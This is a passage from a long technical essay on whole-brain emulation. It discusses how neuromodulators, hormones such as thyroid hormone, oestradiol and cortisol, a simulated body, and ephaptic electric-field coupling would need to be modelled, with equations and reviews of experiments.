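| Spikes per burst before | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| Spikes per burst with the current | 7.6 | 14.4 |

The current excites neurons. In a release circuit, the active neuron controls when its turn ends, so extra excitation lets it fire for longer and slows the rhythm. In an escape circuit, the inhibited neuron controls the switch, and this current seems to do little to speed that neuron's recovery. Morozova and colleagues suggest that such hidden differences caused some of the odd responses in the 2009 experiments.

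This problem affects calibration more than the receptor-map version. Both kinds of circuit received the same current, so one number described the modulator accurately. An emulation with the right synapses and ion channels would respond correctly to the modulator, but one that matched only the normal rhythm might slow down when the real circuit didn't. Modellers should therefore compare an emulation with real tissue at several modulator levels.

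Living circuits may also be more reliable than these artificial pairs, because neurons can adjust themselves. *Neuromodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Neuronal Output* reports that modulators can make the same identified neuron behave more similarly across crabs. In the computer model in *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate to produce robust and modulable neuronal function* (2026), neurons with different ion channels responded reliably to modulation because they adjusted those channels according to their own activity. If real neurons do this, an emulation might need the adjustment rule as well as the map.

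### Which version fits which function

Treating neuromodulation as uniform works best for broad changes of state. Changing one parameter can switch a model cortex between sleep-like and waking-like activity, and arousal predicts much of the neural activity in a resting mouse. An emulation that only had to reproduce these patterns could probably use a few global parameters, although representing arousal would take more than a noradrenaline level.

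The receptor-map version suits cases in which one modulator affects different cells differently, such as the crab's changes of rhythm and the worm's response to serotonin. It seems the most sensible starting point for an emulation because its map is measurable and it has few changing variables.

The receptor-map version is most likely to fail at reproducing learning. Dopamine signals differ between parts of the striatum, and noradrenaline can promote fear learning in one brain region while helping an animal overcome fear in another. An emulation that learns would probably need separate neuromodulator levels for each major target region. We don't know whether it would need them for each synapse. The evidence on patience and randomness of choice comes mostly from behaviour, so it doesn't favour any of the three versions.

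To choose between the three versions, researchers could use fluorescent sensors to measure one modulator at many sites in a learning animal while recording nearby neurons. They could then fit each version to part of the data and test its predictions on the rest. If the local version predicted no better than the receptor map, its extra variables would be unnecessary for those neurons.

An intervention would be more convincing, because small local differences can matter for learning even if they explain little of the variance. Researchers could record a rat's average dopamine level during a task. In a second rat, they could silence the dopamine neurons' natural activity and use light to make all their fibres release dopamine together, adjusting the average level to match the second rat's own successes and failures. If the second rat learned normally, one shared level would be enough for that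 task. Poor learning would be harder to interpret, because light might not reproduce the natural amount and timing of release even when the average looks right.

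## Hormones and the chemistry of the body

Hormones are closer than dopamine to a single brain-wide signal, because glands release them into the blood, which reaches every part of the brain. A modeller could start with one level per hormone and a map of which cells respond. But the brain changes some of these levels locally. Astrocytes take in the thyroid hormone T4 and convert it into the active form, T3. Parts of the forebrain also make oestrogen in both sexes, according to *Dynamic dopamine signaling, prediction error, and microcircuit mechanisms in stress-induced depression-like behaviors*.

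### From the blood to a neuron

The cells lining the brain's blood vessels form the blood-brain barrier, which keeps many substances out of the brain. Steroid hormones such as cortisol and oestradiol (the main oestrogen) dissolve in fat, so they pass through these cells. The thyroid hormone T4 needs transporter proteins to get across. Adrenaline hardly crosses at all and affects the brain mostly through nerves that run from the body to the brain.

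Hormones act on neurons by a slow route and a fast one. In the slow route, the hormone binds to a gene-controlling receptor inside the cell. The cell then makes more of some proteins and less of others, including ion channels and the molecules that build synapses, which changes its excitability and connections over hours or days. In the fast route, the hormone binds to a receptor on the cell's outer membrane and changes the cell's activity within minutes. Oestradiol acts on dopamine circuits by both routes, as *Estradiol and social withdrawal in addiction* describes.

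A model could represent both with one hormone level, H, and a slow trace of it, G:

$$\theta_i(t) = \theta_i^0 + F_i\,H(t) + S_i\,G(t) \qquad \tau_G\frac{dG}{dt} = -G + H(t)$$

Here θ_i is a property of neuron i, such as its threshold, and F_i and S_i are its sensitivities to the fast and slow routes. Suppose τ_G is two days. If H rises and stays high, G moves 2% of the way to its new value in an hour and 86% of the way in four days. G would therefore barely change during a one-hour run, but the run would still need the right starting value of G, which depends on the person's hormones over the previous week.

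### Thyroid hormone and exploration

People with too little thyroid hormone often become depressed, and people with too much can become manic. In *Thyroid hormone remodels cortex to coordinate body-wide metabolism and exploration*, Hochbaum, Hulshof and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the hormone acts directly on the cortex. They injected adult mice with T3, a thyroid hormone, twice a day for three and a half days, then put them in a box with a dark area and a lit area. Mice usually avoid light, but the treated males spent more time in the lit area than males that received an inactive injection. Females showed no significant change, so the team used only males for the rest of the work.

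T3 also speeds up metabolism throughout the body, so the males might have explored more because they were hungry. But sobetirome, a drug that imitates T3 and barely crosses the blood-brain barrier, raised energy use about as much as T3 without changing the time they spent in the light. The team also gave neurons in the frontal cortex a faulty receptor that attaches to DNA but can't bind T3. In those mice, T3 no longer significantly increased time in the light.

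In the frontal cortex, the thyroid hormone T3 raised the activity of 699 genes and lowered that of 414. Only 16% of these genes responded in three or more cell types. Excitatory neurons with long fibres turned on genes that guide growing fibres, while oligodendrocytes turned on genes for making myelin. T3 also strengthened excitatory signals from the opposite hemisphere, but not when the neurons sending them had a faulty T3 receptor.

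To study decisions, the team let thirsty mice choose between two spouts. One gave water on 80% of tries and the other on 20%, and these odds swapped without warning. The mice earned significantly more water by the fourth day of T3 treatment, because they moved to the better spout sooner after each swap. The time constant of this switch shortened by about 30%. T3 made no difference in mice with the faulty receptor in their frontal neurons.

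Hochbaum and colleagues fitted a reinforcement-learning model to the mice's choices. T3 lowered the model's β parameter, which means choices became more random, and left the learning rate unchanged. More random choice helps right after the spouts swap. Suppose a mouse still values the old spout at 0.8 and the newly better one at 0.2. It tries the better spout 5% of the time if β is 5, but 14% if β is 3. If the spouts never swapped, the mouse would get less water with the lower β.

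The injections made the mice hyperthyroid, so the experiment doesn't show what an ordinary fluctuation does. But mice still explored more at about an eighth of the usual dose, and a drug that reduces the body's own thyroid hormone made mice spend less time in the light. In wild grey mouse lemurs, thyroid hormone surges in the wet season, when males also expand their territories, but this is only a correlation.

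### Oestradiol and dopamine

Oestradiol rises and falls over a female rat's reproductive cycle, which lasts four or five days. In 2025, Carla Golden, Christine Constantinople and colleagues at New York University reported that the hormone changes how rats learn from rewards. The Transmitter's *Sex hormone boosts female rats’ sensitivity to unexpected rewards* describes the task. A thirsty rat poked its nose into a central port and heard a tone that indicated how much water was coming. It could then wait at a side port for the water or give up and start another trial.

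Rats start new trials faster when recent water rewards have been large. Females in the high-oestradiol stages of their cycle adjusted their pace to reward size more quickly than males or other females did. But oestradiol did not affect how long they would wait for a given reward, so the difference doesn't seem to come simply from wanting water more.

High oestradiol strengthened both the rise in dopamine after a better-than-expected cue and the dip after a worse one. The rats also had fewer of the transporters that clear dopamine from the nucleus accumbens. Slower clearance could enlarge both changes, as the equation for neuromodulator levels in the earlier section shows. If dopamine is released evenly at rate S and removed at rate k, its level settles at S/k, so halving k doubles the effect of any lasting rise or fall in release. Dopamine would also spread further, and its typical reach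 would grow from 3.5 to 5 µm if it lasted 100 ms instead of 50 ms.

Causal evidence supports part of this account. Activating dopamine fibres with light made the rats start their next trial sooner, and reducing oestrogen receptors in the midbrain abolished the extra sensitivity to reward. The role of the transporters is less certain. *Sex and ovarian hormone cycles alter effects of stimulant drugs* found that, in mice, dopamine release and the maximum speed of its removal both increased in the high-oestradiol stages. Fewer transporters should have slowed removal, so rats and mice may differ, or the number of transporters may not reliably indicate their activity.

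The human evidence is even weaker. *Avoidance Learning Across the Menstrual Cycle* notes that earlier studies of reward and the menstrual cycle included 17 women on average and gave inconsistent results.

If the rat findings are right, oestradiol changes k, which multiplies the effect dopamine is having at the time, so an emulation can't just add the two effects together.

### Stress hormones and memory

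Cortisol, the main human stress hormone, can help or harm memory depending on when it arrives. *Stress and Memory* reports that rats that learned a water maze at 19 °C remembered it better from the second day than rats that learned at 25 °C. Injecting the warm-water rats with corticosterone, the rodent counterpart of cortisol, after training improved their memory as colder water did. But a dose shortly before a memory test makes rats and mice recall less. *Glucocorticoid-induced enhancement of extinction* reports that this effect fades as the hormone level returns to normal and doesn't seem to need changes in gene activity. The effect therefore probably uses the fast route.

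Cortisol's effect on memory also depends on the dose. In an experiment from Schilling's dissertation, 40 people learned to associate faces with descriptions of social behaviour. A week later, each received 0, 3, 6, 12 or 24 mg of cortisol into a vein eight minutes before a recall test. Recall was best at moderate cortisol levels and worse at both extremes. There were only about eight people per dose, so the exact shape of this relationship is uncertain.

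Two types of receptor could explain the curve. Mineralocorticoid receptors bind cortisol tightly and are mostly occupied at resting levels, while glucocorticoid receptors fill up during stress. As the title reports, Rimmele, Besedovsky and colleagues, in *Blocking mineralocorticoid receptors impairs, blocking glucocorticoid receptors enhances memory retrieval in humans*, found that the two have opposite effects on recall. Suppose one type binds ten times as tightly as the other, and recall depends on the difference in their occupancy at cortisol level C:

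$$\frac{C}{C+1} - \frac{C}{C+10}$$

The result rises from 0.20 when C is 0.3 to 0.52 when C is 3, then falls to 0.22 when C is 30. A model that multiplied cortisol by one fixed sensitivity could not produce this, so a model would need to include both receptor types.

Stress has less predictable effects than injected cortisol because it also raises noradrenaline and other signals. *Stress and long-term memory retrieval* calls the evidence inconclusive, with studies finding better, worse or unchanged recall.

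### A human clamping test

Glands release cortisol in pulses, on top of a daily rhythm that peaks soon after waking. Kalafatakis, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Ultradian rhythmicity of plasma cortisol*, tested whether the pulses matter. They gave 15 healthy men a drug that blocks cortisol production and replaced the hormone at 20 mg a day. Each man went through three five-day periods in random order: one with a pulse every three hours, one with a smooth infusion that kept the daily rhythm, and one with tablets three times a day.

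On the fifth day, the men did a working-memory task in which they compared each item with the one shown two or three steps earlier. The table gives average accuracy for the 13 men in this analysis.

| Cortisol supply | Two steps back | Three steps back |
|---|---|---|
| Pulses | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| Smooth infusion | 87.3% | 79.4% |
| Tablets | 85.8% | 80.5% |

Accuracy on the harder version fell with the smooth infusion but not with pulses. This is close to a clamping test, because the total dose and the daily rhythm were nearly the same and only the pulses were missing. But the study was small and took many measurements. In a direct comparison, the difference between pulses and the smooth infusion on the harder version was 6.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 13.5), so it could have been chance. The men's mood did not differ between the two, and they were 4.9 points worse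 at recognising negative facial expressions with pulses.

*Ultradian hydrocortisone replacement alters neuronal processing, emotional ambiguity, affect and fatigue* reports that, in patients whose adrenal glands make too little cortisol, replacing it in pulses improved mood and reduced fatigue compared with the best existing treatment. Standard tablets distort the daily rhythm as well as the pulses, so this result supports the idea that a natural pattern of cortisol matters, but does not show that the pulses were responsible.

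### One hour or several months

An emulation could probably hold thyroid hormone and oestradiol constant for an hour. Holding cortisol constant is riskier. In *Corticosterone pattern-dependent glucocorticoid receptor binding and transcriptional regulation within the liver*, researchers reproduced the natural hourly pulses of corticosterone, the rat counterpart of cortisol, and the level fell from about 374 to 64 nanograms per millilitre in 40 minutes. If the decline was exponential, the level halved about every 16 minutes. A constant cortisol level might still be adequate for an hour of calm conversation, but not if something frightened the emulated person during that hour.

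Over months, the losses would be larger:

| Held constant | What the emulation would lose |
|---|---|
| Thyroid hormone | Seasonal or diet-related shifts in exploration, if humans have them |
| Oestradiol | Changes in reward learning over the cycle, if women resemble rats |
| Cortisol | The daily rhythm and the hormonal response to stress |
| Leptin and other appetite hormones | Much of the difference between hunger and fullness |

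These losses might not stop the emulation from thinking well. People who have lost their thyroid gland usually take one T4 tablet a day. T4 stays in the blood for about a week, so their level varies little, and most of them live normally. Combined contraceptive pills suppress much of the monthly rise and fall in the body's own oestradiol, and women who take them still learn and reason. A person can therefore think well with fairly steady levels of these two hormones. To match how a particular person would change over several months, an emulation would also need to reproduce the variation in their hormone levels.

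Holding a hormone at a fixed level, even briefly, may have lasting effects. *Cortisol suppression impairs retrieval of emotional memory and changes its neural correlates* describes an experiment in which a drug suppressed the normal morning rise in cortisol. People recalled emotional events less well that day, and the brain activity linked to those memories was still different four days later.

### What a body model would have to supply

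The body's chemical environment includes hormones, nutrients, salt, dissolved gases and possibly immune signals. Sandberg and Bostrom judged it "somewhat likely" that an emulation would need to include this environment, and rated the difficulty of doing so as medium. The body contains roughly 2,000 to 2,500 small chemical compounds, and an emulation would need only those that cross into the brain. Most of them change over seconds or longer. Updating all 2,500 once a second would take 2,500 calculations per second, compared with 127 million per second for updating the fly model's 127,400 neurons every millisecond.

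This estimate covers the computing better than the biology. A list of small compounds leaves out protein hormones such as leptin, which comes from fat cells and reduces appetite. Sandberg and Bostrom also warn that a model might have to include interactions between proteins, and they cite an estimate of 650,000 such interactions. A brain scan can't show how quickly a person's glands release each hormone or how quickly the liver removes it, but repeated blood samples before the scan could provide some of these rates.

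The body model also has to respond to the brain. When a person is frightened, the hypothalamus signals the pituitary gland, which signals the adrenal glands to release cortisol, and cortisol then acts back on the brain to limit its own release. A simple version for one hormone is

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = s(t) - \frac{H}{\tau_H}$$

where s(t) is the rate of release and τ_H sets how fast the body clears the hormone. For the rat pulses, τ_H would be about 23 minutes. The emulated hypothalamus would have to control s(t). Playing back a recording of someone's hormones would give the brain realistic levels, but a frightening event in the simulation would not raise cortisol, and a virtual meal would not end hunger.

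### Feeling, motivation and an emulated body

Some researchers think the body does more for the mind than supply hormones. Antonio Damasio argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that feelings largely reflect the state of the body, such as a racing heart, and guide decisions by marking options as good or bad. In *Being You* (2021), Anil Seth traces emotion and the experience of being a self to the brain's predictions about a body it has to keep alive. On such views, an emulation without a body would have nothing to regulate and might therefore have little reason to want anything.

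The evidence that decisions depend on bodily feedback is mixed. Damasio's group asked people to choose cards from decks that won or lost money. Healthy volunteers began to sweat slightly before choosing from the losing decks, even when they could not yet explain what was wrong with those decks. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex did not sweat beforehand and kept choosing badly. But North and O'Carroll (2001) gave the task to people whose spinal cord injuries had cut off much of the feedback from their bodies, and they chose as well as uninjured people. This result weakens Damasio's theory but does not refute it, because hormones and the vagus nerve, which bypasses the spinal cord, could still have carried signals to their brains.

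If the body matters because of the signals it sends, an emulated body could send the same ones. Damasio's theory allows this, since he proposed that the brain can sometimes produce the pattern of a bodily change without the change happening. An emulated body would not satisfy someone who thinks only a living body can support consciousness, because that objection is not about missing signals.

Motivation is easier to test. Researchers could run the same emulation twice, once with a body model that responds to the brain and once with recorded hormone levels. If only the first version looked for food when its energy ran low and stopped after eating, the responsive body would be necessary for that motivation. The test would not show whether either version felt hungry.

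## How electric fields act on neurons: ephaptic coupling

Electric fields act on neurons almost at once, whereas hormones take minutes to days. When a synapse opens or a neuron fires, current crosses the neuron's membrane and returns through the salty fluid between cells. The current creates small voltage differences in this fluid, which change the voltage across the membranes of nearby neurons. This effect, called ephaptic coupling, does not require a synapse.

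An electrode between cells picks up the local field potential, the slowly varying voltage that the summed currents of many neurons produce. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a fainter version, the EEG. Neuroscientists disagree about whether these voltages influence neurons or are only a by-product of their activity. *Field Effects in the CNS Play Functional Roles* (Weiss and Faber, 2010) describes such influence as well established in epilepsy but less clear in the healthy brain.

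### From membrane currents to a voltage between cells

Let σ be the conductivity of the tissue between cells, and let I_v be the current that leaves cells per unit volume. The voltage outside the cells, V_e, then obeys

$$\nabla\cdot(\sigma\nabla V_e) = -I_v$$

The electric field E is the negative gradient of V_e, so it points from higher voltage to lower. For a single small source of current I in uniform tissue, the voltage at distance r is

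$$V_e = \frac{I}{4\pi\sigma r}$$

Brain tissue has a conductivity of roughly 0.3 siemens per metre. A source of 100 nanoamperes (nA) therefore produces about 0.27 mV at a distance of 0.1 mm, where the field is about 2.7 mV/mm.

Unlike this source, a neuron takes in as much current at some places as it releases at others. From farther away, it acts like an electric dipole, a positive and a negative source side by side, and its voltage falls with the square of the distance. The dipoles of parallel neurons that are active together add up, while randomly oriented ones mostly cancel. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, lie roughly parallel, so they can produce a relatively strong field.

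The equation contains no time derivative, so at these frequencies the field at any moment depends only on the currents at that moment.

### How far a field shifts a neuron's voltage

A membrane responds to the difference between the voltages on its two sides, V_m = V_i − V_e. Goldwyn and Rinzel (2015), in *Neuronal coupling by endogenous electric fields*, start from the standard description of a neuron's branch as a thin electrical cable. With synaptic input left out, their equation becomes

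$$\tau\frac{\partial V_m}{\partial t} = -(V_m - V_{rest}) + \lambda^2\frac{\partial^2 V_m}{\partial x^2} + \lambda^2\frac{\partial^2 V_e}{\partial x^2}$$

Here x is the position along the cable, τ is the membrane time constant and λ is the distance over which a voltage change fades along the cable. The last term is the ephaptic one. In a uniform field, V_e changes steadily along the cable, so this term is zero and the field acts only at the cable's sealed ends. Solving the equation for a steady field along a cable of length l gives the voltage change at one end:

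$$\Delta V = E\lambda\tanh\frac{l}{2\lambda}$$

The other end changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. For a long cable, the formula simplifies to field strength times λ. Real neurons have branches on several sides of the cell body, which therefore responds less than the end of an ideal cable. Physiologists measure the ratio directly and call it the polarisation length, L_p:

$$\Delta V = E\,L_p$$

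In pyramidal neurons, the polarisation length L_p is typically 0.1 to 0.3 mm when the field runs along the neuron, and much less when it runs across it. If L_p is 0.2 mm, a field of 1 mV/mm changes the membrane potential by 0.2 mV.

The pyramidal neurons that Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues (2011) studied in *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons* need to rise about 25 mV from rest before they fire. A change of 0.2 mV is less than 1% of that, so this field could not make a resting neuron fire. If other input is already raising the voltage, however, the field can change the time at which the neuron fires:

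$$\Delta t = \frac{\Delta V}{dV/dt}$$

If the voltage rises slowly, by 10 mV in 100 ms, an extra 0.2 mV makes the spike come 2 ms earlier. If it rises by 10 mV in 5 ms, the same 0.2 mV makes the spike come only 0.1 ms earlier. *The goo that binds us*, a 2026 article arguing for a large role for fields, cites shifts of 1 to 3 ms in brain slices, which fits the slower case.

A neuron is more sensitive to electric fields when it is close to its threshold. The table shows the effect of a steady 0.2 mV push on the integrate-and-fire neuron from the first section, which needs a 7 mV rise to fire.

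| Steady synaptic drive | Time to fire without the field | Time to fire with the field |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mV | 24.1 ms | 23.2 ms |
| 7.1 mV | 85.3 ms | 63.8 ms |
| 6.9 mV | Never fires | 85.3 ms |

Random noise can hide such a small effect in a single cell. Anastassiou and colleagues cite noise of 0.2 to 0.4 mV from the neuron's own ion channels, and synapses add much more. But a field pushes thousands of similarly oriented neurons in the same direction, while much of their noise is independent. Averaging over 10,000 neurons reduces independent noise of 0.3 mV to 0.003 mV, far below the 0.2 mV push.

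### Places where a few cells produce a strong field

Some cells are so tightly packed that their fields are far stronger than this. *Neuron matters* credits studies of the goldfish's Mauthner cell with the first clear evidence of ephaptic interactions. Fish have two of these large neurons, which trigger escape from danger. The fibres of inhibitory neurons form a dense cap around the start of each cell's axon (its output fibre), which current cannot easily escape. When the inhibitory neurons fire together, they raise the voltage outside the axon by roughly 10 mV or more. This makes V_m more negative and inhibits the Mauthner cell before the chemical inhibition from the same neurons takes effect.

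Flies' olfactory neurons are arranged similarly, in small groups inside hollow hairs, where they are surrounded by a shared fluid. Su and colleagues (2012), in *Non-synaptic inhibition between grouped neurons in an olfactory circuit*, exposed flies to a steady odour that kept one neuron firing, then added a brief puff of another odour that excited its neighbour. The first neuron fired less during the puff. This inhibition did not require synapses, and it could change the flies' behaviour towards odours.

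In the mouse cerebellum, Blot and Barbour (2014) studied fibres that wrap around the start of the axon of each Purkinje cell, the cerebellum's main output neuron. These fibres form few synapses there, but a spike in them reduced the Purkinje cell's firing without the usual synaptic delay. Han and colleagues (2018) found that neighbouring Purkinje cells in awake mice often fired within a millisecond of each other. This synchrony did not require chemical synapses or gap junctions. One cell's spike changed the voltage outside its neighbour's axon enough to open sodium channels there, which helps to start a spike. A field can therefore excite or inhibit Purkinje cells, depending on which cells produce it and where.

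Goldwyn and Rinzel found a similar dependence on position in a model of the medial superior olive, a part of the auditory brainstem that compares when sounds reach the two ears. In living animals, sound produces voltages of around a millivolt outside the neurons there. In the model, such voltages suppressed firing if spikes began near the cell body and promoted it if spikes began farther away. The voltages also changed the neurons' sensitivity to the difference in arrival times.

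A modeller could represent many of these local effects as extra connections with almost no delay, negative for the fly's smell neurons and positive between Purkinje cells. A connectome doesn't list them as synapses, but the microscope images used to make it could show which membranes lie close together.

It is unclear whether the cortex has many pairs this close. *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, a simulation study from 2026, found that a spike in one pyramidal neuron could change the timing of spikes in another. But the team had bent the two model axons towards each other until the places where their spikes start were only 1 micrometre apart, so the simulation doesn't show how common such pairs are.

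### Adding natural-strength fields to slices of cortex

In most of the cortex, ephaptic coupling depends on the weaker fields that many neurons produce together. Fröhlich and McCormick tested the effects of such fields in *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity* (2010). They kept slices of ferret visual cortex in a fluid that let the tissue produce slow waves like those of deep sleep. In these waves, most neurons fire together during an Up state and fall silent during a Down state.

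According to *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity*, steady fields of 0.5 to 4 mV/mm made the waves more frequent by shortening the Down states. Fields that oscillated at the slices' own frequency made the waves more regular. In the researchers' computer model, both results came from a weak push on many neurons at once, which their synapses then amplified. The team also played back fields recorded in living animals, and *Rational design of transcranial current stimulation (TCS) through mechanistic insights* reports that these strongly enhanced the slices' rhythm.

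In the most informative experiment, a computer measured the slice's activity and immediately applied a field based on it. The waves became more synchronous when this field had the same polarity as the natural one, and less synchronous when the team reversed the polarity. Ole Paulsen, a neuroscientist who was not involved, said in Scientific American's *Cortical Call Out* that the reversed field was the important test because it showed that the brain's own fields contribute to synchrony.

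That conclusion goes a little too far. The applied fields were about as strong as those in an intact brain, and Scientific American describes the set-up as an exaggerated version of the natural feedback loop. If the slice's own field was weaker, the reversed field may have overpowered it instead of cancelling it. The experiment clearly shows that cortical tissue responds to a field of natural strength that follows its activity, but it doesn't measure how much of the slice's synchrony came from its own field.

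To study the effect in single cells, Anastassiou and colleagues placed up to 12 fine glass electrodes in and around pyramidal neurons in slices of rat cortex and blocked the synapses with drugs. They made each neuron fire 2 to 4 times a second by injecting a steady current, then passed a weak oscillating current through an electrode outside the cell. The table shows their results at one oscillation per second. A locking score of 0 means spikes were equally likely throughout the cycle, and 1 means they all came at the same point in the cycle.

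| Current outside the cell | Voltage outside the cell | Field | Locking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 nA | 0.07 mV | 0.74 mV/mm | 0.046 |
| 50 nA | 0.14 mV | 1.49 mV/mm | 0.060 |
| 100 nA | 0.28 mV | 2.96 mV/mm | 0.098 |
| 200 nA | 0.55 mV | 5.86 mV/mm | 0.145 |

Natural fields are typically below 5 mV/mm, so most of these values are realistic. The locking was reliable but weak. If a neuron's firing rate rises and falls smoothly over the cycle, a score of 0.046 means it peaks about 9% above its average, and 0.145 means 29%. The number of spikes didn't change significantly. When the team recorded four neighbouring neurons at once, a 1 Hz field drew their spikes towards the same part of the cycle, although no synapses were working.

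Slow fields had more effect than fast ones. The weakest field locked spikes at 1 Hz, but at 30 Hz only the strongest had a significant effect. Anastassiou and colleagues found that the voltage across the membrane still followed the field at 100 Hz, so the effect must weaken at the step where that voltage influences spikes. The result suggests that fields are more likely to play a role in sleep rhythms and slow hippocampal rhythms than in the fast rhythms that often accompany attention.

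### Waves that cross a cut

Researchers can't learn how tissue responds to its own field just by applying one from outside, but they can get closer by cutting the tissue, which removes the synapses between two pieces but lets current pass through the fluid. In *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice*, Chiang, Durand and colleagues (2019) used a drug to make slices of mouse hippocampus produce slow waves, which travelled at about 0.1 metres per second. After the team cut a slice in two and put the pieces back together, a wave in one piece could still start a wave in the other, but not when they moved the pieces farther apart. Applying a local field of natural strength could alter or block the waves' movement.

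Hunt and MacIver (2026), in *A historical review of ephaptic field research*, call this the first unambiguous proof that ephaptic coupling alone can support "meaningful, bidirectional information transmission". They say the gap was up to 400 micrometres wide. The experiment is good evidence that fields can pass activity from one group of neurons to another, at least when a drug has made the neurons more excitable. But a wave that only starts a similar wave in neighbouring neurons transmits little information beyond the fact that it arrived.

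In the hippocampal slices, a wave took about 10 ms to move one millimetre, because neurons in each new patch had to reach threshold before the wave could continue. The electric fields themselves travel far faster than synaptic signals, as *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain* points out.

Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, cut slices of ferret cortex to test whether one piece could change another's rhythm. The slices produced slow waves about once every four seconds without a drug to induce them. The team triggered waves on one side of the cut with tiny puffs of glutamate and watched the other side. In one slice, the other side sped up from 0.43 to 0.77 Hz when the team triggered waves at 0.66 Hz, then slowed to 0.23 Hz when they reduced the triggering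 rate to 0.33 Hz. Such changes took about 17 seconds on average.

The team saw an effect in 10 of 16 slices. Larger changes on one side went with larger changes on the other, and this relationship explained 42% of the variation. But the analysis covered 15 changes in 10 slices and seems to have left out the six slices with no effect, which would make the link look stronger than it was.

As a control, the team turned one piece upside down. The voltage still crossed the cut, but the rhythm on the other side no longer followed. A dipole pushes neurons towards firing only if they point the right way, whereas a chemical leaking across the cut should work in either position. This result would be very convincing in a larger sample, but it came from only five frequency changes in three slices. The team also showed that the voltage could cross when Teflon separated the two sides, but did not report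 repeating the rhythm test with the Teflon in place.

A triggered wave of about 530 microvolts produced only 6.7 microvolts 1.5 mm away across the cut. Even if all of that voltage dropped over 1 mm of tissue, the field would be about 75 times weaker than the 0.5 mV/mm that affected Fröhlich and McCormick's slices. The voltage would be much larger closer to the source, reaching about 170 microvolts at 0.3 mm by the inverse-square rule. If the effect is real, it probably begins in a narrow strip of neurons beside the cut, whose synapses then spread the change.

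Rebollo and colleagues expect stronger effects in an intact cortex, because each patch there has neighbours on every side. In their model, a patch between two active neighbours had an average synchrony score of 0.24, while one surrounded by six averaged 0.38. But they estimate that during waking, when neurons fire out of step, ephaptic coupling would affect only about 1% of the firing rate. The slice experiments are therefore more relevant to deep sleep than to perception or thought.

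### The claim that fields organise memory in monkeys

*In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation* (Pinotsis and Miller, 2023) makes the much bolder claim that electric fields guide neural activity in awake animals and help link the areas that hold a memory. The claim is based on recordings from monkeys as they briefly remembered a location and then looked towards it. The recordings came from two frontal areas that help control eye movements.

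The recordings were local field potentials. Pinotsis and Miller used a model to estimate the neural activity behind them, then calculated the electric field this activity would produce. They tested whether the calculated field helped predict later neural activity, and found more influence from field to activity than from activity to field. They did not manipulate any electric field in the animals.

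Cunha, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Can ephapticity contribute to the brain complexity?*, say the results "strongly suggest" that fields play a causal role. Hunt and MacIver treat the results as demonstrating that role. But a statistical test of this kind can indicate influence where there is none. Suppose 100 recording sites all follow one shared signal, and half of the variance at each site is independent noise. Averaging all the sites reduces the noise to about 1% of the variance. The average will therefore help to predict what each site does next, even if it has no effect on any of them.

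A calculated field is also a weighted sum over many neurons, so it could predict their activity for the same reason. The data are compatible with Pinotsis and Miller's hypothesis, but also with neurons that communicate only through synapses. Slow fluctuations in arousal or attention could provide the shared signal.

### Are field potentials causes or by-products?

Jalaldoust and Zabeh (2025), in *A Causal Formulation of Spike-Wave Duality*, explain why more recordings of the same kind would not settle the question. Let W be the waves in the field potential and B be an animal's behaviour. Recordings can show that B differs when W differs, written P(B | W) ≠ P(B). To find out whether W affects B, researchers have to set W themselves and check whether behaviour changes:

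$$P(B;\,do(W)) \neq P(B)$$

Here "do" means that the experimenter sets the value, as the hat on C did in the earlier formula for causal specificity. Without such an experiment, a causal claim needs explicit assumptions about which variables affect which others and about what the recordings missed.

The same problem affects an argument by Anastassiou and colleagues that fields matter. They noted that people remember pictures better when neurons in the hippocampus fire in closer step with the field, and that the weak fields they applied produced a comparable increase in locking. This shows that the field could cause the locking in people. But synapses that drive a neuron also help produce the field around it, so the neuron would tend to fire in step with the field even if the field had no effect on it.

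If a field changes spikes and those spikes change behaviour, then the field is a cause of the behaviour. Jalaldoust and Zabeh therefore also reject a common argument on the other side, made by some neuroscientists, that fields are a by-product because spikes explain behaviour once one has measured enough of them. For an emulation, what matters is whether the field changes the next spikes, given the present state of the neurons and synapses. Slice experiments show that a field of natural strength can do so.

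*Neural Synchronization Through Electric Field Effects* (Shifman and Lewis, 2017) says that researchers generally assume electric fields have a negligible effect outside a few well-described circuits, partly because fields are diffuse and don't select particular targets. Many models therefore calculate the field only after a simulation has finished, as *A generalized platform for modeling electric field effects on neuronal dynamics* (Shifman and Lewis, 2018) notes. Such models can't show whether the field matters, because it never affects the simulated neurons.

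Fields are somewhat more selective than this implies. *Cell class-specific electric field entrainment of neural activity* (Lee et al., 2024) found that excitatory neurons in rodent and human cortex locked to both slow and fast fields, while common inhibitory types locked mainly to fast ones. *The goo that binds us* cites such results as evidence that fields can control specific parts of a circuit. But the selectivity comes from the cells, much as dopamine's effects depend on receptors. A modeller could therefore use one field and give each cell type its own sensitivity to it.

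### Timing or a separate message

The evidence suggests that in most of the cortex, fields adjust the timing of spikes but don't carry separate information. The fields Anastassiou and colleagues applied shifted when spikes occurred without significantly changing their number, and no experiment described above shows a cortical field carrying information about what an animal saw or remembered to distant neurons. A field can't store such information either, because it disappears when the currents that produce it stop.

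Timing can still matter. In the first section's example, a neuron fired if two groups of signals arrived together, but not if one came 10 ms late. It would still fire if one group came up to about 6 ms late, so a 2 ms shift would usually make no difference. The same shift could matter more in a circuit that depends on small timing differences, such as the auditory brainstem, or in a network where most neurons are close to threshold.

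A field also contains information that a spiking network lacks, since many of the currents that produce it never lead to a spike. All of that information is present in the membrane currents themselves, however, so an emulation that calculated these currents could work out the field. It would then add one term to the integrate-and-fire equation:

$$\tau_m\frac{dv_i}{dt} = -(v_i - V_{rest}) + g_i + \mathbf{L}_i\cdot\mathbf{E}(x_i,t)$$

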